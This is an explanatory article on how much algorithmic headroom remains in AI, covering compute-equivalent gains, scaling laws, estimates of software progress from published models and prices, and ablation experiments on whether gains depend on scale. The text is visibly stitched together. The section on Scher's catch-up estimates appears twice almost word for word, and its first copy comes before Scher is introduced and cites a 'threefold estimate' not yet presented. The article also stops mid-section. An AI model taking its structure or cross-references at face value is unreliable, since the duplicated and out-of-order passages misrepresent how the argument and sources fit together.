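# How much unexploited algorithmic headroom remains in AI, and how to estimate it

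## What algorithmic headroom means

Algorithmic headroom is the gain in AI capability or efficiency that better software could still deliver on the same hardware. AI systems improve partly because developers spend more computation on training them, and partly because developers get more out of each unit of computation. Gains from everything other than extra computation are called software progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running collection of estimates from a research group that tracks trends in AI, includes better algorithms, data and training techniques under that term. Many people still say "algorithmic progress", although some of the gains come from data. Researchers can measure past gains from published models, with difficulty, but they have no such evidence for future gains. Informed people disagree about whether those will amount to a small multiple or many orders of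 magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten).

Two DeepMind language models illustrate algorithmic headroom. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the training text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans many academic subjects, improving on Gopher by more than 7%.

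Gopher and Chinchilla took nearly the same amount of computation to train. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation for training computation, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. For Chinchilla this comes to 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training computation). For Gopher, using the rounded token count in *EfficientLLM* (2025), it comes to 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or 5.0 × 10²³. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of various sizes, with no new chip or type of network, and concluded that developers should double the text whenever they double the parameters. That works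 out at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

### Putting a number on a software gain

Training computation usually means the FLOP of the final training run, excluding the experiments that led up to it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less computation for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop GPT-5. The final run includes pretraining, a long first stage on general data, mostly text, and post-training, which is everything developers do to the model afterwards, such as teaching it to follow instructions. Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more computation in pretraining than in post-training. Developers then introduced new post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before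 they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining computation.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its training computation. For language models, the error is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in unseen text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted the curve L = L₀ + a·C^(−α), where L is loss and C is training computation, to a series of small Transformers, the network design behind current language models. They set L₀, the loss that no amount of computation can remove, at 1.9 and found an exponent α of 0.093. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the removable part of the loss by about 19% (10^(−0.093) ≈ 0.81), and halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much (2^(1/0.093)).

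People quote software gains in such large factors because these curves are so flat. If an improvement lowers the removable loss by a tenth at the same budget, a developer without it would need about three times the computation to reach the same loss on the curve with α = 0.093. Hoffmann and colleagues, using different data and a different tokenizer, found a steeper exponent of 0.154, which makes the same improvement worth only a factor of two.

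Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this conversion the compute-equivalent gain. To measure it, researchers train one model with computation C and without the improvement, and record its performance. They train another with the same C and with the improvement, then estimate C′, the computation the original method would need to match the improved model. The gain is C′/C, so it is 5 if the original method needs five times the computation. Each run has to use its computation as well as it can, or the ratio will partly reflect inefficient training. Davidson and colleagues also warn against treating a gain of 5 on one test as equal in value to five times the computation, because extra computation tends to help on most tasks, while many improvements help on only one kind.

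Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching from the 2020 rule for splitting a compute budget to Chinchilla's rule gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They treat this gain as a function of compute because the two rules perform about equally well at small budgets and the difference widens as budgets grow.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in software efficiency, or the amount of computation the old software would have needed for the same result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) combined a 300,000-fold growth in the computation behind the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold gain in software efficiency, measured on image recognition, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale the contributions add, with about 5.5 orders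 of magnitude from more computation and 1.4 from software, for a total of 6.9.

### Three amounts under one name

"Headroom" can refer to any of three amounts, and they may differ by many orders of magnitude.

The smallest kind of headroom is usually the gain a developer could get now by applying ideas that somebody already knows. After March 2022, a laboratory that still split its budget the way Gopher did had this kind of headroom and could learn from a published paper how to use it. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) gives an example over a longer period. With the same training computation, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, does substantially better on MMLU than GPT-3 from 2020. But one laboratory may not have access to what another knows. In the discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by the AI safety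 researcher Steven Byrnes, a reader pointed out that Gopher matches two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of their computation. Byrnes answered that the difference could come from better data, since Gopher's training set held about twenty times as much text from books, or from unpublished know-how.

Headroom also includes gains that nobody has found yet but that researchers could find and use on today's hardware. The size of these gains depends on the hardware in two ways. First, a method has to work at budgets that developers can afford. Ho thinks reasoning training, for example, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Second, someone has to be able to run the experiments that reveal the gain. Gundlach and colleagues argue that an improvement that grows with scale can look modest or even harmful in a small test,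 so researchers without enough compute can miss it. Conversely, Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones.

The last sense of headroom is the whole distance to the effective limit, the best efficiency that any software could reach on given hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put it at about 13 OOMs in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. They separately estimate about 6 OOMs from better chip technology and 5 from making more chips with energy captured on Earth. All three are in effective compute, so they add up to about 24 OOMs, but only the 13 from software are room for better algorithms.

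Discovering a gain moves it from the undiscovered stock to the known stock, and adopting it removes it from the known stock. Chinchilla's rule was discovered and adopted within a short time. The distance to the limit shrinks only with adoption, and we can't infer from its size how quickly people can cover it. Davidson and colleagues note that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does. The 13 OOMs figure is therefore the wrong starting point for a two-year forecast.

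### Cheaper, or possible for the first time

A compute-equivalent gain describes doing the same thing with less computation. The ratio C′/C is a poor measure of software changes that let people do things no practical amount of computation had allowed before. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier that outperformed every earlier system in 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. This figure leaves out whatever computation AlexNet itself saved over its predecessors. To suggest how large such omissions can be, they imagine scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it plays Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. That could easily have taken a thousand times more computation than AlphaGo used, or worse. They concede that if the comparison goes back to brute-force search, the factor becomes astronomical and stops meaning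 much.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho explains that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce that run's results with less computation, but it does not give a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP anything better. Estimates of "catch-up" progress include this kind of saving. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast the computation needed for an already demonstrated capability falls. The best models do not necessarily improve at anything like that rate.

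Much of the work on network design falls between these extremes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained model recipes from 2019 to 2025 at equal budgets and found that the newer ones saved little computation, but they doubt that this result captures the recipes' value. As runs grow, the signals that adjust the parameters explode or vanish and memory runs out, and much model research has gone into removing these obstacles. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's, and a technique that only prevents failures in much larger runs would seem useless at that scale.

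Byrnes excludes training from human feedback, reasoning and tool use from his tally of efficiency gains because he thinks nobody can really quantify them as efficiency. One reader objected that a much smaller model with these methods matches a larger model without them, so the gain can be measured in compute. But the same reader also wrote that reasoning training had let models do advanced mathematics that was far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4, which somewhat supports Byrnes. The answer depends on the case. The gain has a compute equivalent, however large, if the old method's curve would eventually reach the new performance. If the curve flattens out below that level, no compute equivalent exists, and an estimate in orders of magnitude will miss the change entirely.

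### Near the ceiling, or a long search

Byrnes wrote the essay in response to a debate older than language models. One side, here called the near-ceiling view, thinks that people who try to do something in machine learning very quickly come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware permit. Byrnes loosely associates this view with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The other side, here called the long-search view, thinks that many improvements remain, that finding them will take many thousands of person-years, and that together they would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

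Christiano put forward a strong version of the near-ceiling view in 2018. He suggested that twenty smart graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software tools of 2017, could plausibly come close to the state of the art in three years. Byrnes leans the same way. He estimates that, excluding the Transformer and its proper tuning, the core learning algorithm has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018. He also says that he is not an expert on training language models and that analogies from one technology to another are weak evidence.

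The Chinchilla episode does not settle the matter. Defenders of the near-ceiling view can argue, as Byrnes does, that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that researchers corrected it soon afterward. But the leading laboratories trained a generation of models with the wrong ratio of parameters to training data, and it took hundreds of training runs to show this. Image recognition seems to fit the long-search view better. Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain in training efficiency they measured to at least five separate ideas, including better normalization of signals inside the network and automated search for network designs. Byrnes says their analysis might support the opposite conclusion to his, but that he did not check.

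Byrnes's near-ceiling view covers only attempts to do the same thing more efficiently, and leaves room for paradigm shifts, in which people do something different. (Christiano, he notes, does not concede even that.) The near-ceiling view is therefore consistent with a distance of 13 OOMs to the effective limit. Most of those gains would require a change of method, and once somebody found the new method, its users would exhaust the easy gains quickly. Byrnes's expectation of a sudden jump rests partly on this. On the long-search view, the same 13 OOMs would arrive in many small pieces, each requiring labour and experiments. A forecast therefore needs estimates of both the size of the headroom and the way it is divided up, which are separate unknowns.

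### Making the estimate, and who needs it

An estimator can start by measuring how fast past gains came, using published models and then controlled experiments, and correcting the result for gains that depend on scale, come from data or arrive after pretraining. The next steps are to ask what the record of discoveries implies about the ones still missing, and to set an upper limit from the human brain and from physics. The estimator can then compare the answer with fields that overlooked easy gains for years, and with particular ideas that AI researchers may be neglecting now. It makes sense to put odds on a sudden jump, or to ask how fast automated research could use up what is left, only after these steps.

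Forecasters need to know how much algorithmic headroom remains because better software lets the same chips do more. Ho points out that if software improves quickly, a laboratory could build a system of a given capability with much less computation, and therefore much sooner, and others could soon copy it.

People who write rules in terms of training computation need it as well. If a rule applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, then after a tenfold software gain a developer can train a model as capable as those at the threshold with 10²⁵ FLOP, and that model is exempt. Ho's best guess is that software currently improves about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. The right adjustment to the threshold depends on whether gains at the frontier carry over to smaller runs, and Gundlach and colleagues find that many past gains did so only in part. *Notes on Implications of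 Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats this dependence on scale as moderate evidence that restricting algorithms would not work without also restricting computation. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the large gains appear only in large runs, a cap on computation would also slow the discovery of better software.

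## Measuring past efficiency gains from published models

Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training computation and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. Scher then set capability levels five points apart on the index. At a score of 30, for example, five models in turn set the record for the least training computation between December 2024 and September 2025. The line through these records falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, or about 17-fold.

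The slopes differ widely between levels, so the overall result depends on how one combines them. The median is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold, which gives a halving time of about three months. A mean with weights that Scher chose by judgement is 1.76, or 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60, and gives a halving time of about two months. After considering other evidence, Scher expected a 20-fold gain over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

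As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the computation to train, and beat it on benchmarks. That is a saving of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and generates many more tokens, so it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

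Scher's result is compatible with the threefold estimate because the two measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues counted only pretraining and scored models on predicting text. Scher's benchmark scores also reflect what developers do after pretraining, and developers could train the later models on the outputs of earlier ones.

Most estimates of software progress are based on published models. Researchers need to know when each model came out, how capable it is and how much computation its training took. Developers often keep the amount of computation secret, so researchers rely on outside estimates and leave many models out.

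There are two ways to estimate a rate of progress from published models. The fixed-level method picks a level of capability, finds each model that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fits a line through those models over time. The slope is the rate at which the required computation falls. The fitted-law method starts from a scaling law, adds a term that makes computation more effective every year, and adjusts the constants until the formula matches the models in the dataset. The fixed-level method assumes little about how computation and capability are related, but it uses only a handful of models. The fitted-law method uses far more models, but its estimate will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

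Some researchers report a halving time and others a yearly factor. If the computation needed for a given result halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. A halving time of eight months therefore gives a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, per year. When halving times are short, a small change in them makes a large difference to the yearly factor, which is 16 at three months and 64 at two.

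### Early results from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, AlexNet's accuracy, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They trained open-source models themselves, so they didn't have to estimate how much computation other people had used. A 44-fold fall in seven years is about five and a half halvings, or one every 15 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

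Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu applied the fitted-law method to image recognition in 2022. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found a halving time of nine months. That is a gain of 2.5 times a year, or about 650-fold over seven years, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold. Some of the difference may come from the accuracy level chosen, since AlexNet's accuracy was easy to match by 2019 and newer methods may have saved more compute on harder targets. Still, the two estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, even though the field has open models and a standard test.

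### A scaling law that improves with time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the fitted-law method to language models. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and could use 231 of them, dated 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the loss on three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Researchers had reported results on these datasets for years, so old and new models could be compared.

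One study starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become. It replaces N with N·e^(g₁t) and D with D·e^(g₂t), where t is the number of years since a reference date, so a year of progress has the same effect as a larger model and more text. Because training computation is about 6ND, this progress increases effective compute at the rate g₁ + g₂, doubling it every ln 2/(g₁ + g₂) years.

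The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also ranked about 90 variants of the formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The conference version of the paper (2024) gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The central estimate has held up across versions, but the interval now includes almost every rate that anyone has seriously proposed.

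If the central rate held from 2014 to 2023, software multiplied effective compute by about 22,000, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, adding six orders of magnitude for a total of 10.3. The 22,000 is an extrapolation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, and they would not expect to find one, because hardly anyone in the early years used enough compute on an old design to make such a comparison possible.

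The same formula can estimate the gain from a single invention. Adding a separate term for Transformers gave them a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation. The comparisons used different tasks and different older designs, so both numbers could be right.

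### A line through the record-setters

In his December 2025 MIRI essay on catch-up progress, Aaron Scher applied the fixed-level method to models from 2023 to 2025. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training computation, measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and set a level at every five points of the index. At a score of 30, for example, five models in turn set the record for least training computation between December 2024 and September 2025. The line through them falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, or about 17-fold.

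The slopes vary widely between levels, so the overall result depends on how one combines them. The median is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold, which corresponds to a halving time of about three months. A mean with weights that Scher chose by judgement is 1.76, or 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60 and which corresponds to a halving time of about two months. After considering other evidence, Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

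As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it on benchmarks, and took roughly a tenth of the computation to train, equivalent to a saving of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it generates many more tokens and takes more computation to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

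Scher's result is compatible with the threefold estimate because the two measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues counted only pretraining and scored models on predicting text. Scher's benchmark scores also depend on what developers do after pretraining, and the later models could learn from the outputs of earlier ones.

### What happens when benchmarks fill up

A fixed-level estimate needs a test that separates old models from new ones, but few tests do so for long. Strong models soon score close to the maximum, and weak models score close to zero on the replacement test. In Scher's data, GPT-4, with a score of 21.5, is the earliest model to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because older and weaker models lack either a score or a computation estimate. A model that used less computation probably passed the lowest levels before GPT-4 did, so the lines at those levels start from too much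 computation and fall too steeply.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues dealt with saturation by putting 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link the tests.

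One study modeled capability as C = k·ln F + b, where F is training computation, k measures how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the software. It estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, to avoid counting better algorithms as an effect of more computation. Three families from Meta had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

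Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in k cause large errors in the result. With b rising at 0.297 a year, a k of 0.20 gives an annual factor of 4.4, and a k of 0.12 gives 12. Those are the highest and lowest values of k among the three families, each of which has only four models. When the researchers recalculated everything with one family at a time, they got 4 times a year from Llama 2 and 20 times from Llama 3.1. Their full range across the families is 1 to 50 times a year, though a later summary by Ho gives 2 to 50.

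Other methods applied to the same data gave a wider range of estimates. A fixed-level analysis gave gains of 2 to 400 times a year, depending on the level, with a median of 10. An ordinary regression on computation and date gave 20 times a year. When the researchers estimated k from all models at once, which tends to attribute some of the software's gains to computation, the estimated rate at the frontier fell to 2.7 times a year.

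Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make software progress look too fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked this by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ones they don't. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of the yearly progress of 0.55 units, and the difference was not statistically significant. An effect of that size can't explain the gap between threefold and sixtyfold.

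### Short lines, laggards and unequal laboratories

A line through very few points can give absurd results. At a score of 45, Scher's line is fitted to six models released in less than seven months, and its slope is 4.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 30,000-fold. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less computation, according to the estimates, although training methods had not leapt forward that week. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a more extreme case in GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If that pace continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold.

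The fixed-level method is also more sensitive to underestimates of a model's computation than to overestimates. It always picks the model with the least computation, so a model with an underestimate is likely to set the record, while one with an overestimate usually drops out. An early version of Scher's analysis found gains of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models.

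One reader of Scher's essay objected that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the result. Many people think their developers used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so a later model that matches them with far less may only show that they were wasteful. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim that they were the main cause. The reader had also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with inefficient and efficient laboratories. That would still be an improvement, because a single average doesn't describe either case.

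Differences between laboratories also bias the fitted-law method, because its formula assumes that every developer in a given year has the same software. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how. If laboratories with weak methods compensate with more data, the models with the largest datasets perform worse than they would with average methods. The fit then underestimates the value of data and attributes the remaining improvement to the passing years, which overestimates software progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the fit underestimates software progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

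The published estimate of a threefold yearly gain may be too high. Experiments that hold the algorithms constant put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit put it near 0.04. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to β, so it may be about nine times too large. Dividing the logarithm of the threefold gain by nine reduces the gain to 3^(1/9), or 1.13 times a year. Hernandez and Brown wrote in 2020 that a doubling every five years, or 1.15 times a year, would be a clear sign that progress had slowed.

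Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute their low β to the size of the models in their data. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 also makes the full correction hard to believe, because it implies efficiency gains of 2 to 5 times a year over five years. Some of that gain comes from post-training, though, which the fitted law leaves out.

### Testing a single rate

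The tenfold best guess comes from Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, who reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. It covers all training computation, including post-training, and its 80% interval is 2 to 50. The table puts the main results on one scale.

| Source | Coverage | Yearly factor | Range | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none given | 0.2 |
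| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 64 | 0.4 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 | 0.8 |
| MIRI | Catch-up on a benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16 to 57 | 2 to 200 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 |

Ho tests the tenfold yearly rate by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Its design is more elaborate, but Ho doesn't think the two models look different enough to explain a factor of a million. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, and that some of the newer methods save more compute as training runs grow.

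Ho thinks progress may also have sped up with the recent growth of post-training. Four years of threefold annual gains followed by two of tenfold gains would multiply to 8,100-fold, which is much easier to believe than a millionfold. Neither number means that anyone could now match GPT-2 with that much less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found no compelling evidence that modern methods let very small models match much larger ones.

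### Prices as a second record

Developers who don't disclose their training computation still publish their prices, which have fallen quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model through a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. It fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

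Part of this fall has nothing to do with software. Sellers can cut their profit margins, so the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone may host and which competition should keep close to cost. The rates for these models were 4.6 and 4.7. Chips also get about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, and dividing by that improvement (1/0.7, or 1.43) leaves 3.2 and 3.3. These figures still include distillation, which gives users a cheap model only after somebody has paid for an expensive one. Developers can also lower the price by training a small network on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, which makes the model cheaper to run but the training less efficient.

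The threefold figure also depends on which models one counts. When the sample includes all open-weight models, not only the record-setters, the hardware-adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which means no progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues attribute this to many developers pursuing other goals, such as speed. Prices also fell faster for stronger models, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

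An earlier analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) found that token prices may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year at constant benchmark performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues think their own rates are lower partly because they priced whole benchmark runs rather than tokens. Newer models, especially those that reason at length, use more tokens on the same test, so the fall in price per token overstates the saving. Cottier and colleagues' data also go back to April 2023, when prices may have been changing unusually fast, and include far fewer models per benchmark.

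*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, lists three sources that imply halving times of six to eight months: Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and the adjusted price trend. Byrnes thinks the three figures have quite different explanations. They reflect pretraining, an insider's impression and the cost of running models, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools the price-based rate with three training-based ones and gets 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

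Estimates of past software progress from published models range from roughly 0.4 to 1 order of magnitude a year, and Ho's interval widens the range to 0.3 to 1.7. The evidence that progress has been rapid is fairly good, but the estimated rate could be several times too high or too low.

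## Measuring gains by experiment and checking whether they depend on scale

Developers adopt better methods every year, but they also train with more computation. A trend line through record-setting published models therefore can't show how much of a gain would have appeared if computation had stayed the same. To find out, researchers have to train both the old and new methods themselves and control how much computation each one uses.

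The usual experiment is an ablation. A researcher takes a modern training recipe, replaces one component with its older version, retrains the model, and measures the component's compute-equivalent gain at a chosen level of loss. The researcher then repeats the comparison with smaller and larger models, because the gain may change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They retuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for every variant and used a loss of 5.3 as the finish line, because every variant could reach it. The gains were modest. SwiGLU, a newer activation function, was worth a factor of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of tokens, was worth 1.44 over the method in the original Transformer. Normalizing signals before the attention step,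 in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, was worth 1.87 compared with normalizing them afterwards. The standard optimizer, AdamW, beat a simpler one by 1.67. (An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters.)

Multiplying such factors together overstates the combined gain because they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to get something close to the Transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 3.55, but they measured 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of network for language before the Transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory along. The total gain was 7.9, against 21.7 from multiplying the parts. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do far worse than it did in a Model T. Putting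 one old part into a new system therefore exaggerates how much that part matters. Using individual training curves instead of fitted ones gives 2.7 rather than 1.33, which is still below 3.55 but makes the size of the shortfall less certain.

For improvements they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues included rough factors from other people's work: 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total gain to a factor of about 76. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000 for the same years, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

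### How a gain can grow with computation

One explanation is that the gains are larger in larger runs. Suppose the removable loss of the old method falls as aC^(−p), where C is training computation, and that of the new method falls as bC^(−q). On a plot with logarithmic axes these are straight lines with slopes −p and −q. An old-method run with computation C reaches a loss of aC^(−p). The new method reaches the same loss with some other amount, C_new, for which

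b·C_new^(−q) = a·C^(−p), and therefore C_new = (b/a)^(1/q) · C^(p/q).

The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain = C / C_new = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q).

If p equals q, the lines are parallel and C drops out, so the gain is the same at every size and a single test can measure it. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with C as long as both lines stay straight. If q is smaller, the gain shrinks.

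If p = 0.06 and q = 0.09, the exponent is 1 − 0.06/0.09, or one third, so every thousandfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by ten. A method that breaks even at 10¹⁶ FLOP would give a tenfold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 100-fold gain at 10²² and a 1,000-fold gain at 10²⁵. At 10¹³ FLOP it would look ten times worse than the method it should replace.

In this formula, C is the old method's computation, the convention that Gundlach and colleagues use. If C is instead the new method's computation, the exponent becomes q/p − 1, which is one half in the example, and a thousandfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 32. The two lines are the same under either convention, but gains can be compared only when they are measured with the same one.

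### From the LSTM to the Transformer

To find out whether scale explained the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer, a 2017-style Transformer and an LSTM at many sizes. The Transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs went up to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same web text and searched for good learning rates separately for each architecture at eleven sizes. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

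The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017 version and 0.067 for the LSTM. Between the two Transformers, the gain grows as computation to the power 1 − 0.089/0.093, or about 0.04, so a thousandfold increase in computation raises it by only a third. Between the LSTM and the modern Transformer the power is 0.28, and the same increase multiplies the gain by about seven. Later refinements of the Transformer shifted the scaling line while barely changing its slope, but the switch from the LSTM made the line steeper.

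Extended to larger budgets, the fitted lines make the switch from LSTM to Transformer worth 77 at the computation used in 2017 and 352 at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP used in 2023. Chinchilla's rule adds its factor of 3.7, and everything that doesn't depend on scale adds 2.6. The total is 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year since 2012, and on a logarithmic scale the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule supply 88% of it. That leaves a factor of 6.5 between this total and the 22,000 of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which Gundlach and colleagues think could come from better data, tokenizers, errors in the slopes or many small improvements they didn't count. (They revised the paper in November 2026. Earlier commentaries quote older figures, such as 91 for the 2017 gain.)

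Algorithms improved much less in small runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think the gain may have been only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give for hardware.

### Progress relative to what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm researchers use as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the one before. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers, which they assume always need twice as much computation.

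The formula explains the 63%. If training budgets grow fivefold a year, the gain over the LSTM rises by 5^0.28, or about 1.6 times, even if nobody invents anything. A researcher who kept comparing against the LSTM could measure rapid progress indefinitely, even if the newest models gained nothing over the previous year's.

This weakens any argument from past rates to remaining headroom. Headroom is how much software can improve on today's methods, and a rate measured against the methods of 2012 may contain very little information about that.

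### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

The zero growth against ordinary Transformers depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts networks give a fixed twofold gain. In such a network, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can have far more parameters without more computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold figure from the literature and did not train any mixture-of-experts networks.

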